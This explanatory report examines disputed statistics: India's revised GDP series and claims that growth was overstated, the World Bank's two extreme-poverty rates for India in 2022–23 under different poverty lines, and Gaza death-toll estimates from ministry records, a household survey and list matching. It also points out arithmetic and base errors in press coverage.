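The new method has already produced results that outsiders find odd. In April–June 2026, nominal manufacturing value added grew by 7.7% and real value added by 9.2%, which implies that the price of value added fell by 1.5% even though input and output prices rose. For the whole economy, nominal growth of 10.3% and real growth of 7.8% imply inflation of only 2.5%. *Economic Outlook & Macro Trends*, from the Indian rating agency ICRA, calls this surprising given the much higher inflation in other indices. Consumer prices had risen by 3.9% and wholesale prices by more than 9%.

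PIB replied that the three measures cover different things, and that a fall in the price of value added does not mean that factory prices fell. This is sound, since rising prices for imported oil, for example, push up the cost of living without raising the price of what India itself produces. But it does not show that 2.5% was the right figure. Subtracting consumer inflation from nominal growth would have given real growth of 6.4%. That method is too crude for official accounts, because households buy only part of what an economy produces, but the result indicates how much real growth depends on the price adjustment. In the following quarter, nominal growth was 12.5% and real growth 7.9%, according to Xinhua's *India's GDP grows 7.9 pct in Q2 FY2026-27* (2026), so the implied inflation rate rose to 4.6%.

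### Subramanian's argument that growth was overstated

Arvind Subramanian was the Indian government's chief economic adviser from 2014 to 2018. In June 2019, he argued in a Harvard working paper, *India's GDP Mis-estimation*, that the methods introduced in 2015 had overstated growth by about 2.5 percentage points a year between 2011–12 and 2016–17. Official growth averaged about 7% over that period, but he estimated actual growth at about 4.5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.5% to 5.5%.

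Subramanian began with 17 indicators of economic activity that do not come from the national accounts, including electricity consumption, vehicle sales, exports and bank credit. Most of them rose and fell with official GDP before 2011, but most did not afterwards. He then compared India with about 70 other countries, estimating how GDP growth usually relates to growth in credit, electricity use, exports and imports, and testing whether India departed from that relationship after 2011. India's official growth was roughly normal for its indicators in the earlier period but much too high for them in the later one. He thought manufacturing was a major source of the problem, partly because of the way MoSPI adjusted for prices.

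The Economic Advisory Council to the Prime Minister published a rebuttal later that month. It objected that Subramanian had chosen indicators mainly related to industry, although services produce more than half of India's GDP and agriculture a substantial part of the rest. It also criticised him for relying on a private data company and for leaving out tax data. Subramanian had left out tax receipts because changes in tax policy can alter them without any change in output. MoSPI defended its estimates, saying they followed accepted procedures.

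The council's most serious objection is about services. If India's growth had shifted toward software, finance or other services that use little electricity and few imported goods, the old relationship would have changed even if the GDP data were perfect. Comparing India with other countries removes changes that affected every economy, but not a change specific to India. The confidence interval does not account for such a change either, because it assumes that the relationship stayed the same. But MoSPI did not rebut the argument about prices by appealing to accepted procedures, because a common method can still perform badly when oil prices collapse.

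The IMF later identified some of the same weaknesses. In its November 2025 annual review of India, it gave the national accounts a C, the second-lowest of four grades, which means that shortcomings in the data somewhat hamper the IMF's monitoring of the economy. It cited the outdated 2011–12 base year, the use of wholesale prices in place of producer prices, single deflation, and gaps between GDP measured by production and by spending. The grade supports Subramanian's view that the methods needed improvement, but it does not confirm his estimate, because the IMF assessed the adequacy of the data and did not estimate the size or direction of any error in growth.

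### What the 2026 series settles

The new series addresses several of these criticisms. It uses double deflation for manufacturing and agriculture, and MoSPI has stopped using single deflation. NewKerala's *India Revises GDP Base Year to 2022-23 for More Robust Economic Data* reported that Saurabh Garg, the ministry's secretary, presented the series as a response to the IMF's concerns. The February version still used the old wholesale price index because the new producer price index was not ready. When MoSPI switched to the new index and added updated production data in August, estimated real growth rose by only 0.1 percentage points in each year from 2023–24 to 2025–26, according to MoSPI's *National Accounts Statistics* (2026). At least for those years, the choice of price index seems to have mattered much less than critics might have expected.

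The evidence on whether the old series exaggerated growth is mixed. Growth over 2023–24 and 2024–25 averaged 7.8% a year on the old base and about 7.2% on the new one after the August revision. The old series therefore overstated growth by about 0.6 points a year, entirely because of 2023–24. In manufacturing, the industry Subramanian worried about most, the new methods raised estimated growth in 2024–25 from 4.5% to 9.3%. MoSPI attributes this increase to more detailed data as well as the new price adjustment, but the published figures do not show how much each contributed.

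None of these years falls within the period that Subramanian studied, but the size of the economy offers an indirect test. If official figures had overstated real growth by 2.5 points a year for five years, real GDP would have been about 12% too high by 2016–17. The new series puts nominal GDP in 2022–23 only 2.9% below the old figure. This is some evidence against a large error in the amount of activity that MoSPI recorded, but it does not refute Subramanian, because a faulty price adjustment can inflate real growth without affecting nominal GDP.

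The production and spending estimates of GDP also still differ. MoSPI now reconciles them with supply and use tables, which trace each product from domestic production or import to final use. In the February release, the discrepancy was zero for 2022–23 but rose to 1.2% of real GDP in 2024–25 and 1.5% in 2025–26. PIB expects it to shrink as fuller data arrive, as it did for earlier years. Policymakers mostly use the recent figures, which are the least fully reconciled.

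Outsiders can at least examine the methods. IANS's *MOSPI releases publication on data, methodologies for compiling new GDP series* (2026) reports that the ministry published a consolidated account of them on 21 September, nearly seven months after it released the series. Some former official statisticians had already defended the revisions in Business Today's *'Methodology is very robust'* (2026), noting that earlier changes of base year had also altered the estimates.

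### A growth rate calculated from two series

A new dispute began when MoSPI published GDP for April–June 2026. Critics claimed that nominal growth would have been only 2.6%, not 10.3%, if the government had not lowered the figure for the previous year. PIB gives four vintages of that earlier figure, nominal GDP in April–June 2025:

| Vintage | Base year | Nominal GDP, April–June 2025 | Growth to April–June 2026 |
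|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025 | 2011–12 | ₹86.05 trillion | 2.6% |
| February 2026 | 2022–23 | ₹80.32 trillion | 9.9% |
| June 2026 | 2022–23 | ₹80.44 trillion | 9.7% |
| August 2026 | 2022–23 | ₹80.00 trillion | 10.3% |

The last column compares each vintage with the August 2026 figure for April–June 2026, ₹88.27 trillion. Only the last row gives a valid growth rate, because both its figures come from the same vintage. The 2.6% compares a total on the new base with one on the old base, so part of it reflects a change in measurement rather than in the economy. PIB makes a smaller version of the same mistake by naming the February figure of ₹80.32 trillion as the relevant comparison. That figure has the right base year but is two vintages out of date, and it does not give the published 10.3%.

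Other analysts made a more careful criticism. They argued that growth had exceeded expectations partly because MoSPI had lowered the figures for the previous year, as Mondal (2026) reported in *GDP revisions result of new, improved indicators, not correction of errors*. PIB replied by explaining how the ministry compiles quarterly estimates. In simplified form,

GDP this quarter = GDP in the same quarter last year × (indicators now ÷ indicators then)

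The indicators include cement production, steel consumption and sales of commercial vehicles. If the ministry lowers last year's GDP, this year's estimate falls by the same proportion and the growth rate stays the same. This answers the accusation of an arithmetical trick. But MoSPI introduced new production and price indices in the same August update, and those can change the growth rate. The formula can't be used to judge whether they improved it.

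Real growth rates are just as easy to confuse. Agarwal's *India's Q1 FY26 GDP hits five-quarter high at 7.8%, beats RBI forecast* says that in August 2025 MoSPI reported growth of 7.8% for April–June 2025, on the old base. A year later, MoSPI reported 7.8% for April–June 2026, on the new base. News On AIR's *India's real GDP growth rate rises to 7.8% in first quarter* (2026) gives the revised rate for the earlier quarter as 6.9%, so on a consistent basis growth had risen by almost a percentage point. Someone who compared only the two original reports would miss this increase.

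The new series starts in 2022–23, so nobody can yet use it to calculate India's growth over the past decade. MoSPI plans to publish a back series, which recalculates earlier years to match the new base. In September, Business Today's *All data sources in public domain* (2026) reported that it was still due by the end of 2026. The ministry intends to apply its new methods to the years back to 2011–12 and to link older figures to those years by a simpler calculation. The back series will therefore cover the period that Subramanian studied, but MoSPI did not run its annual survey of informal businesses in that period, so it will have to estimate part of these businesses' output from older data.

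## Extreme poverty in India: two World Bank rates for the same year

In April 2025 the World Bank estimated that 2.3% of Indians lived in extreme poverty in 2022–23. In June it put the figure at 5.3%. Both rates come from the same household survey, and neither contains an arithmetic error. Between the two releases, the World Bank raised its international poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day. It classes people whose daily consumption falls below that line as extremely poor.

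The Indian government's press office, the Press Information Bureau, publicised both rates. Its factsheet *India’s Triumph in Combating Poverty* (2025) reported the first on 26 April, and its *India’s Poverty Story Transformed* (2025) reported the second on 7 June.

### How survey answers become a poverty rate

Between August 2022 and July 2023, India's statistics ministry asked 261,746 households what they had consumed. The World Bank's methods note, *India* (2025), explains how the Bank turned the answers into poverty rates. The Bank calculated each household's consumption per person per day, adjusted it for price differences between regions and months, and restated it in the prices of a base year.

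The poverty line is in international dollars, each of which buys what a US dollar buys in the United States. Comparing it with Indian consumption requires a PPP rate. Data For India's *The World Bank's estimates of poverty in India* gives a simple example: if a basket of goods costs $100 in the United States and ₹2,000 in India, the PPP rate is ₹20 to the dollar. The World Bank's rate for household consumption is ₹19.47, so

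$3.00 × 19.47 ≈ ₹58 per person per day, at 2021 prices

The older line of $2.15 used 2017 prices. India's PPP rate was almost exactly the same in 2017 as in 2021, so the older line was worth ₹42, or about ₹51 in 2021 Indian prices. For India, the line therefore rose by about 15% in real terms, much less than its 40% increase in dollars.

Raising the poverty line by 15% more than doubled the poverty rate because many Indians live just above the old line. The table shows the World Bank's results for several lines, all in 2021 international dollars. The old $2.15 line equals $2.60 in these units.

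| Line | Rupees per day | Poor in 2011–12 | Poor in 2022–23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2.60 (the old $2.15) | 51 | 16.2% | 2.3% |
| $3.00 | 58 | 27.1% | 5.3% |
| $3.40 | 66 | 38.0% | 10.0% |
| $3.80 | 74 | 48.7% | 16.3% |
| $4.20 | 82 | 57.7% | 23.9% |

Sampling error is small by comparison. The standard error of the 2.3% rate is about 0.1 percentage points, while raising the poverty line by ₹7 a day adds three points to the rate. The last row shows the World Bank's line for lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India. The World Bank considers a line of this kind more appropriate for India than the extreme poverty line, but the extreme poverty rate is usually the headline figure.

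### Where the $3.00 comes from

The World Bank derives the international line from the lines that poor countries set for themselves. National lines are hard to compare directly because they are in different currencies and often vary by region. As Our World in Data's *$3 a day* (2025) explains, the World Bank looks for the consumption level that reproduces each country's official poverty rate. Ethiopia's official rate in 2015 was 23.5%. In the World Bank's data, 23.5% of Ethiopians consumed $2.59 a day or less, so $2.59 counts as Ethiopia's line.

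For the 2025 revision, the World Bank took the median of the national poverty lines of 23 low-income countries. According to the World Bank's *June 2025 Update to Global Poverty Lines* (2025), the median was Burkina Faso's line of $3.04, which it rounded to $3.00. It had obtained the $2.15 line in a similar way from 28 countries.

Our World in Data calculates that American inflation alone would have raised the line only to $2.38. Most of the rest of the increase came from higher national poverty lines. Several low-income countries had adopted better surveys, which recorded more consumption, and had raised their lines to match. This is a good reason to prefer 5.3% to 2.3% as the rate for 2022–23. The 2.3% rate compares consumption from India's new survey, which also records more than earlier Indian surveys did, with a line that mostly reflects older surveys in other countries.

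The Press Information Bureau claimed that India's new data had influenced the global benchmark and led to "a more realistic poverty line". This is wrong, since India is not a low-income country and has not set a new national line since 2014. India's data changed only the estimated number of people below the line.

### Seven days or thirty

India's older surveys asked households what they had consumed over the previous 30 days for all items, from milk to televisions. The 2022–23 survey asked about the past seven days for foods such as milk, vegetables and meat, the past year for clothing, schooling and durable goods, and the past 30 days for most other things.

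The ministry had tested the effect in 2011–12 by giving each set of questions to about 101,650 households. Data For India's *Changes in the World Bank's measurement of poverty in India* reports that the new questions raised measured spending by 12% in rural areas and 10% in urban ones. A third version, which used the one-year period for infrequent purchases but kept 30 days for food, raised it by only 1% and 3%. Most of the increase therefore came from asking about food over a week. People probably forget some of what they ate three weeks ago, but they can also mistakenly include purchases from before the week began. The test cannot show which method is closer to what people consumed.

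The 2022–23 survey used only the new questions, so the World Bank recalculated the 2011–12 rate from the households that had answered them. This lowered the rate on the $2.15 line from 22.9% to 16.2%. The World Bank also improved its price adjustments, added the market value of subsidised food and free school uniforms to consumption, and removed durable goods, jewellery, hospital stays and rent. The Press Information Bureau and Data For India therefore overstate the effect of the recall period when they attribute the whole reduction to it. According to the World Bank, the changes to what counts as consumption lowered the rate from 17.2% to 16.2%, or one percentage point. The recall period and price adjustments together account for the other 5.7 points.

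Free food had a larger proportional effect in the later year, when India's ration programme was bigger. Including the value of free and subsidised items, with no other change, would have lowered extreme poverty in 2022–23 from 3.2% to 2.0%. In Brookings' *India eliminates extreme poverty*, Surjit Bhalla and Karan Bhasin left out free food and still found a rate of 2%, but they used an even older poverty line of $1.90 at 2011 prices. Their rate is close to the World Bank's 2.3% but measures something different.

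### Valid comparisons and false trends

The revisions left three published rates for 2011–12 and two for 2022–23. Only two of the six possible pairs of rates, one from each year, measure the change on a consistent basis.

| 2011–12 | 2022–23 | Apparent fall, in points | Is the comparison valid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16.2% | 2.3% | 13.9 | Yes, both use the old line |
| 27.1% | 5.3% | 21.8 | Yes, both use the new line |
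| 16.2% | 5.3% | 10.9 | No, the line changes |
| 27.1% | 2.3% | 24.8 | No, the line changes |
| 22.9% | 5.3% | 17.6 | No, the line and the method change |
| 22.9% | 2.3% | 20.6 | No, the method changes |

Someone who combined 16.2% from an April article with 5.3% from a June one would calculate a fall in poverty half as large as the new line shows. The opposite combination would overstate the fall. Even when both rates use the same line, the choice of line affects how fast progress appears. The fall is larger in percentage points on the new line, but proportionally larger on the old one (86% against 80%).

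In April 2026, *Reproducibility package for India's Long-Term Poverty Trend, 2011-12 To 2023-24* (Lestani, Devpura and colleagues, 2026) applied the World Bank's method to the next Indian survey. Outlook India's *World Bank* (2026) reports the resulting rate for 2023 as 2.6%. This rate uses the $3.00 line, on which the 2022–23 rate was 5.3%, so measured poverty roughly halved in a year. Comparing it with the 2.3% for 2022–23, which uses a different line, would wrongly suggest that poverty rose slightly. The fall is remarkably fast, since the real consumption of people near the line would have had to rise by about an eighth, judging by the distribution in 2022–23.

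Until June 2025, the World Bank's database included annual Indian estimates for 2015–16 to 2021–22, among them a rate of 12.9% for 2021. The India Forum's *Imputation-based Poverty Monitoring in India Post-2011* explains that household records from an official 2017–18 survey were missing. The World Bank's researchers had therefore used other data to estimate what a survey would have found. The World Bank removed these estimates because they were not comparable with the new ones, but reports and downloaded files from before the revision still contain them.

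### More poor people in the world, fewer in South Asia

The World Bank (2025) raised its estimate of extreme poverty worldwide in 2022 from 713 million people to 838 million, or from 9.0% of the population to 10.5%. In sub-Saharan Africa, the rate rose from 37.0% to 45.5%, adding 111 million people. South Asia was the only region where the rate fell, from 9.7% to 7.3%, or by 45 million people. The higher poverty line raised the estimate there too, but India's new survey data lowered it by more.

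Our World in Data estimates that if the line had risen only with American inflation, the new data would have shown about 540 million people in extreme poverty in 2024, roughly a fifth fewer than the old data did. With the line at $3.00, the total was 817 million, an increase that reflects the higher line and does not mean that the world became poorer.

The World Bank has revised the world rate for 2024 several times since June 2025, when it was 10.0%. It raised the rate to 10.3% in September 2025 (World Bank, 2025). In March 2026 it raised the rate again to 10.4%, mainly because of a new survey in Pakistan (World Bank, 2026). In September 2026 it lowered the rate to 10.1%, or 824 million people, mainly because the latest Indian survey had replaced an extrapolation (World Bank, 2026). The World Bank also now groups Pakistan and Afghanistan with the Middle East and North Africa, so its current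 rate for South Asia is not comparable with the 7.3% from June 2025.

### Errors that spread with the new figures

The June factsheet from the Press Information Bureau stated that the new line would have added 226 million people to the world total, that India's data had removed 125 million, and that the net increase was 125 million. But 226 minus 125 is 101. The net increase matches the World Bank's totals, since 838 million minus 713 million is 125 million, so one of the other two numbers must be wrong. The writer most likely repeated the net figure where India's contribution belonged. If 226 million is right, India's data removed about 101 million. Outlook Business reprinted the factsheet's numbers unchanged.

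The Week's *Extreme poverty in India down to 5.3 pc in 2022-23* (2025) did the same and made a second error. It reported that 54,695,832 Indians lived on less than $3 a day in 2024 and that the poverty rate was "thus" 5.44%. But India has more than 1.4 billion people, so 54.7 million is less than 4% of them. The number of people is plausible as a projection for 2024, after further growth, though no projection of poverty can be accurate to the last person. The source of the 5.44% is unclear. It is close to the 5.25% that the government's factsheet gave for 2022–23, so the writer may have combined figures for different years, but this is a guess. The factsheet's own figures for 2022–23, 5.25% and 75.2 million people, are consistent with each other.

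The same article has 5.3% in its headline and later says that the extreme poverty rate fell from 16.2% to 2.3%. A reader, or an AI system that retrieved only one of the two passages, could take either 5.3% or 2.3% as the rate for 2022–23.

Another mismatch appeared in October 2026, when the summary of Outlook India's article said in one sentence that 496 million Indians left poverty from 2011 to 2023 and that the extreme poverty rate fell from 27.1% to 2.6%. Only about 344 million Indians were below the extreme line in 2011–12, so 496 million could not have risen above it. *India's poverty rate projected to decline to 12.1% by 2028* (Bishnu J, 2026) makes clear that the 496 million figure is for the $4.20 line. On that line, the rate fell from 57.7% to 16.1%, which works out at about 500 million people.

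The number of Indians who have escaped poverty therefore depends heavily on the poverty line. The government's April factsheet gave 171 million for the $2.15 line. The government's June figures imply 269 million for the $3.00 line over the same years.

### Whether the two surveys are comparable

Himanshu, an economist at Jawaharlal Nehru University in Delhi, objects to the valid pairs too. In *The World Bank's revision of its poverty estimates is befuddling* (2025), he pointed out that the World Bank compares the 2022–23 survey with earlier ones even though it admits they are not comparable. The World Bank lists him among its advisers on the new method. His longer critique in The India Forum, *What Lies Behind the World Bank’s Estimates of Low Poverty and Inequality* (2025), adds that some of the changes are unique to India and that some contradict the advice of the World Bank's own commission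 on poverty. He concludes that the estimates are "of doubtful integrity".

The World Bank's note supports much of the factual part of this criticism. It lists several changes in the survey that could have altered measured poverty in 2022–23:

| Change since 2011–12 | Likely effect on measured poverty |
|---|---|
| 405 items on the questionnaire instead of 347 | Lower, because longer lists prompt people to report more |
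| Three monthly visits instead of one | Lower, because people tire less and remember more |
| New rules for choosing villages and households | Lower, because they favour better-off households |
| Interviews on computers instead of paper | Higher, judging by an experiment in Tanzania |
| Urban share of the sample still about 28%, not 35% | Higher, because rural areas are poorer |

The last effect is small. Reweighting the World Bank's rural and urban rates to an urban share of 35% lowers extreme poverty on the old line by about 0.1 percentage points. The first three could matter more, and they all make the fall in poverty look larger than it was. In the past, India ran old and new designs side by side to measure such effects, but it did not this time. The World Bank accepts that nobody can establish the size or even the direction of the overall bias.

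The World Bank's results for different lines allow a rough test. Suppose the new design made every household's consumption look 13% higher than the old design would have. Correcting for that has the same effect as raising the line from $3.00 to $3.40, so the comparable rate for 2022–23 would be 10.0% instead of 5.3%. To account for the entire fall from 27.1%, the new design would have to inflate consumption by about 45%, which is hard to believe. Gaurav Datt, who co-wrote the research behind the original dollar-a-day line, similarly concludes in *The Great Indian Poverty Debate* (The India Forum, 2025) that poverty has probably fallen but economists disagree about how much.

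The World Bank argues that filling an 11-year gap in the evidence required some compromises on comparability. It recalculated the 2011–12 rate using the same recall periods and definition of consumption as for 2022–23, and published the code. In its sensitivity checks, correcting extreme values and using different measures of household size made almost no difference, but the choice of price index mattered more. When the World Bank adjusted for inflation using the prices that surveyed households had paid, instead of the consumer price index, the estimated extreme poverty rate for 2011–12 fell from 16.2% to 12.9% on the old poverty line, while the rate for 2022–23 stayed the same. The World Bank calls the trend robust. Poverty still falls steeply with this adjustment, but the measured decline is about a quarter smaller.

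The years without published survey data add to the doubt. Using leaked tables from the 2017–18 survey, the economist S. Subramanian (not the former chief economic adviser who disputed India's GDP) suggested that poverty had risen slightly since 2011–12. If he was right, the entire fall in poverty happened in the five or so years after that survey, which included the pandemic.

### India's own poverty measures

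The World Bank advises using a country's own poverty line to judge poverty there. India's last official estimate is 21.9% for 2011–12. It uses the method of a committee led by the economist Suresh Tendulkar, which set separate lines for the rural and urban areas of each state. These averaged about ₹800 a month per person in rural areas and ₹1,000 in urban areas. Critics thought these lines were too low. In 2014, a second committee, led by C. Rangarajan, proposed lines of ₹972 for rural areas and ₹1,407 for urban areas, which put poverty in 2011–12 at 29.5%. The government never adopted these. Himanshu blames the lack of an updated national line for the reliance on the World Bank's figures.

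The government's attitude to those figures has changed. Asked in the Parliament of India about a 2008 World Bank paper, the government said it did not use estimates based on the international line, partly because the line did not distinguish between rural and urban areas. The World Bank now adjusts for price differences between the two. Dwivedi (2025) reports in *Updated consumption survey data helps revise global poverty estimates of Bharat* that a finance minister cited the decline in extreme poverty to parliament in December 2025.

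The minister also cited multidimensional poverty, which counts deprivations in areas such as health, schooling and housing instead of measuring consumption. According to the World Bank (2026), one such index fell from 53.8% in 2005–06 to 16.4% in 2019–21, and the World Bank's own version was 15.5% in 2022–23. These rates support the view that living conditions have improved, but they cannot show whether 2.3% or 5.3% is the better estimate of extreme poverty, because a family can consume more than ₹58 a day per person and still lack a toilet or a school place. The national rates also hide large regional differences, from below 1% in Kerala to as high as 35% in Bihar. Those two figures would be more useful than any national rate to an official deciding where to spend an anti-poverty budget.

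## Deaths in Gaza: ministry records, a household survey and list matching

*Violent and non-violent death tolls for the Gaza conflict* (Spagat, Pedersen and colleagues, 2026) used a survey of 2,000 households to estimate that there were 75,200 violent deaths between the start of the war on 7 October 2023 and 5 January 2025. The Gaza Ministry of Health had recorded 49,090 deaths for the same period. On 5 December 2026, the ministry put the Palestinian death toll since the war began at 74,812, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *İsrail'in ateşkese rağmen Gazze'ye düzenlediği saldırılarda son 48 saatte 3 Filistinli hayatını*. This later count is close to the survey's estimate only by coincidence, since it covers 23 more months.

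*Traumatic injury mortality in the Gaza Strip* (Jamaluddine, Abukmail and colleagues, 2025) compared lists of the dead and estimated 64,260 deaths from injury up to 30 June 2024, when the ministry's total was 37,877. Both research teams concluded that the ministry had missed many deaths. Critics have argued that the ministry, which is part of the Hamas-run government, exaggerates the toll.

### What the ministry counts and leaves out

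In the first months of the war, the ministry counted only bodies that reached hospitals, according to Dawn. After many hospitals stopped functioning, it added two other methods. From January 2024, relatives could report a death through an online form that asked for the person's name, age, national ID number and place of death, NZ Herald reported. The ministry also began to include deaths reported by what it called reliable media sources, and outsiders know very little about how it does this. *Untangling the UN's Gaza Fatality Data*, a critique from the Washington Institute, an American think tank, puts the share of the total that came from media reports at 46% by the end of March 2024.

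The ministry publishes the names of the dead it has identified. Its list of 30 June 2024 recorded the ID number, name, sex, age and month of death of 28,185 people, according to *Maternal and neonatal outcomes in a cohort of pregnant women during conflict*, which matched the list against UN refugee records. About a quarter of the 37,877 deaths in the ministry's total were therefore not on the list.

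The ministry's total leaves out people still under rubble and people whose families buried them without registering the death. WHYY's *Why the U.N. revised the numbers of women and children killed* explains that it also leaves out deaths from disease, hunger and lack of treatment. The ministry does not distinguish civilians from fighters.

In May 2024, the ministry's total included about 10,000 dead whom it had not fully identified. It did not include about 10,000 other people who were missing, many of them presumably under rubble. A World Health Organization (WHO) spokesman confused the two groups at a briefing, where he described 10,000 victims as missing and not yet identified, according to a summary by UN Geneva (2024).

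The ministry's toll also depends on when it was announced, because it includes only the deaths recorded by then, which are fewer than had occurred. The Journal reported the ministry's toll on 9 January 2025 as 46,006. A year later, Spagat and colleagues used 49,090 for a period ending on 5 January 2025, so the ministry had presumably since added about 3,000 earlier deaths. Rescuers have recovered another 859 bodies since the ceasefire of October 2025, so deaths can enter the total long after they happened.

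### The Gaza Mortality Survey

The Palestinian Center for Policy and Survey Research, an institute in Ramallah, carried out the interviews between 30 December 2024 and 5 January 2025. Interviewers asked one adult in each household to list everyone who had lived there on 6 October 2023, plus any children born since. They asked what had happened to each person only after the list was complete, which made it harder to add dead relatives who had lived elsewhere. Otherwise, two brothers in separate households could both report their father's death, and the survey would count him twice.

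The teams could enter only two of Gaza's five governorates, Khan Younis and Deir al-Balah. Fighting and movement restrictions kept them out of North Gaza, Gaza City and Rafah, but most residents of those three had fled to the other two, so the researchers sampled them there. They chose 200 small areas (70 in residential neighbourhoods, 41 in shelters such as schools and 89 in tent camps) and interviewed ten households in each. In the shelters and camps, each team interviewed only households from one particular inaccessible governorate. Of the 2,058 eligible households, 58 refused.

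The households accounted for 9,729 people, of whom 393 had died violently. That is 4.0% of the sample, but the researchers could not simply apply this percentage to the whole population, because the sample contained too many men and too many small households. They gave each person a weight, which is the number of Gazans whom that person represents. They then adjusted the weights until the sample matched the population by age and sex, home governorate, household size and type of dwelling. Adding up the weights of everyone who died violently gives 75,200. Without the adjustment, the estimate would have been 85,200. The standard error is 5,920, so the 95% confidence interval is

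75,200 ± 1.96 × 5,920 ≈ 63,600 to 86,800

The ministry's 49,090 is well below the lower end.

The survey also produced an estimate of 16,300 non-violent deaths. Many of these people would have died without a war, so the researchers subtracted the number that US Census Bureau projections implied for the same period:

6,348 × 86/365 + 6,188 + 6,043 × 2/365 ≈ 7,716

The three large numbers are the projected deaths for 2023, 2024 and 2025, and the fractions are the parts of 2023 and 2025 included in the calculation. Subtracting 7,716 from the unrounded estimate leaves 8,540 excess non-violent deaths, with a 95% confidence interval of 4,540 to 12,500. This interval excludes uncertainty in the projection, so the real uncertainty is larger.

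A much higher figure, about 186,000, had circulated since July 2024. *Counting the dead in Gaza* (Khatib, McKee and Yusuf, 2024) suggested that the war might cause four indirect deaths for every direct one, and applying that ratio to the ministry's toll at the time, 37,396, gives the higher total. Many people repeated it as an estimate of deaths so far, but it was a projection that included future deaths, and the ratio came from other wars. Spagat and colleagues found about one excess non-violent death for every nine violent ones. They point out that ratios vary widely between wars, and that a database of deaths in the Kosovo war classified only 281 of 13,517 as indirect. But conditions in Gaza worsened after their survey, with famine in Gaza City by August 2025, and they think the ratio has probably risen, so the figure of 8,540 is out of date as a measure of the whole war.

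### How far the survey's estimate could move

When the interviews took place, between 449,000 and 494,000 people, more than a fifth of the pre-war population, were still living in areas the teams could not enter. The researchers assumed that people who stayed had died at the same rate as people from the same governorate who fled, although those who stayed may well have faced more danger. The teams also could not interview households in which nobody had survived. Both gaps probably make the estimate too low. Respondents may have reported too many deaths, which would make the estimate too high, but interviewers told them they would gain nothing by taking part.

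The table shows how the estimate changes under different assumptions. The last two rows use the researchers' own figures for the closed areas and for missing people, who are counted as alive in the main estimate.

| Assumption | Violent deaths to 5 January 2025 |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 75,200 |
| Leave out the team that recorded the most deaths | 64,100 |
| Do not weight the sample | 85,200 |
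| Higher mortality in the closed areas | 80,500 to 95,500 |
| Every missing person died violently | 87,400 |

The second row matters because one of the ten teams recorded 100 of the 393 violent deaths. The researchers found this team had worked in five heavily attacked areas and in three shelter areas that gave priority to families with casualties. Interviews with and without a supervisor present showed no discrepancies. Even without this team's data, the confidence interval starts at 54,100, above the ministry's count.

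The article gives two different rates of violent death for Rafah. The rate is 3.8% of sampled people in the text, the second-highest of the five governorates, but 2.9% in a table, the lowest. The table must be right, since the survey recorded 35 violent deaths among 1,220 people from Rafah.

### Estimating a total from overlapping lists

Jamaluddine and colleagues used capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed to estimate animal populations. It estimates a total from the overlap between incomplete lists. If two lists of the dead share most of their names, few deaths are probably missing from both. If they share few names, many deaths are probably missing. With two lists,

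*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ ÷ *m*

where *N* is the estimated total, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of names on both.

Suppose 100 people have died in a town, but nobody knows the total. The hospital has listed 60 of them, a newspaper has printed obituaries for 50, and 30 names appear in both. The hospital list therefore includes 30 of the 50 people with obituaries, or 60%. If it also includes 60% of all the dead, the total is 60 × 50 ÷ 30 = 100. The two lists together contain 80 different names, so 20 people are on neither.

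This works only if the lists are independent, so that being on one does not make a person more or less likely to be on the other. Suppose well-connected families tend both to take their dead to the hospital and to publish obituaries. The overlap might then be 40 names, and the formula would give only 75 deaths. If families published obituaries mainly for people who never reached the hospital, the overlap might be 20, and the formula would give 150. Poor matching also distorts the result. A researcher who missed five of the 30 shared names because of different spellings would estimate 120 deaths.

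The researchers had three lists of deaths in Gaza: the ministry's hospital records, its online form and obituaries on social media. The first two came from the ministry and may well depend on each other. Relatives could have used the form mainly for deaths that no hospital had recorded, which would reduce the overlap and make the estimate too high. Families with a working internet connection could have been more likely both to complete the form and to post an obituary, which would make the estimate too low.

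With a third list, researchers can allow for some of this dependence. Each death belongs to one of eight groups, seven for the possible combinations of lists and one for deaths on none of them. Researchers know the size of the first seven groups and use a model to estimate the eighth. Jamaluddine and colleagues fitted several models, which allowed for different dependencies between lists, and averaged the results. This gave the estimate of 64,260, with a 95% confidence interval of 55,298 to 78,525.

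According to Spagat and colleagues, the intervals from the plausible models ranged from 47,457 to 88,332. Even the lowest figure is a quarter higher than the ministry's 37,877. But the data cannot reveal a dependence among all three lists at once, because only the size of the unknown eighth group would show it. The researchers also had difficulty with variant spellings, and some people on the ministry's lists may have died of natural causes. Both problems could make the estimate too high, though leaving out missing people could make it too low.

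The household survey did not use any of these lists, so its similar result substantially supports the list study's estimate. The list study implies that the ministry missed 41% of deaths by mid-2024, and the survey implies that it missed 35% by January 2025. The two estimates are harder to use for measuring change over time. Between those dates, the ministry's count rose by about 11,200 and the estimates rose by about 10,900. If the ministry had still been missing 35% of new deaths, the estimates should have risen by about 17,000. The ministry may have been catching up on earlier deaths, but each estimate has an interval more than 23,000 deaths wide, so the smaller rise could easily be due to chance.

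### A percentage with the wrong base

The gap between the ministry's count and the survey's estimate is 26,110 deaths. As a percentage, it depends on which number is the base:

26,110 ÷ 75,200 = 34.7%

26,110 ÷ 49,090 = 53.2%

The ministry's count is therefore lower than the estimate by 34.7% of the estimate, or 53.2% of the count. The table gives both percentages for each study.

| Period from 7 October 2023 | Ministry's count | Estimate | Count is below estimate by | Estimate is above count by |
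|---|---|---|---|---|
| To 30 June 2024 | 37,877 | 64,260 | 41% | 70% |
| To 5 January 2025 | 49,090 | 75,200 | 35% | 53% |

Many reports on the first study confused the two percentages. The confusion began with a press release from The Lancet, the medical journal that published the study, which called the estimate "41% higher" than the ministry's 37,877. Scimex's *Deaths from traumatic injury in Gaza ‘exceptionally high’ and under-reported* reproduces the release. The Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Gaza war toll likely significantly undercounts deaths, says study* (2025) states first that the ministry undercounted by 41% and then that the estimate was about 41% higher. Applying the press release's percentage to the ministry's count gives 37,877 × 1.41 ≈ 53,400, which is below the study's confidence interval.

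The error was still circulating after the survey came out in February 2026. Middle East Online's *Gaza death toll 50% higher than reported, says Lancet study* used the right base for the survey in its headline, but then wrongly described the earlier estimate as 41% above the ministry's count. Calling the survey's estimate "a third higher" than the count would be the same mistake, and would understate it by almost 10,000 deaths. The correct wording is just as short. *Fragmented geographies and trauma pathways in the Middle East* (2026), a medical article, gives the ministry's under-reporting as 41% and 34.7%.

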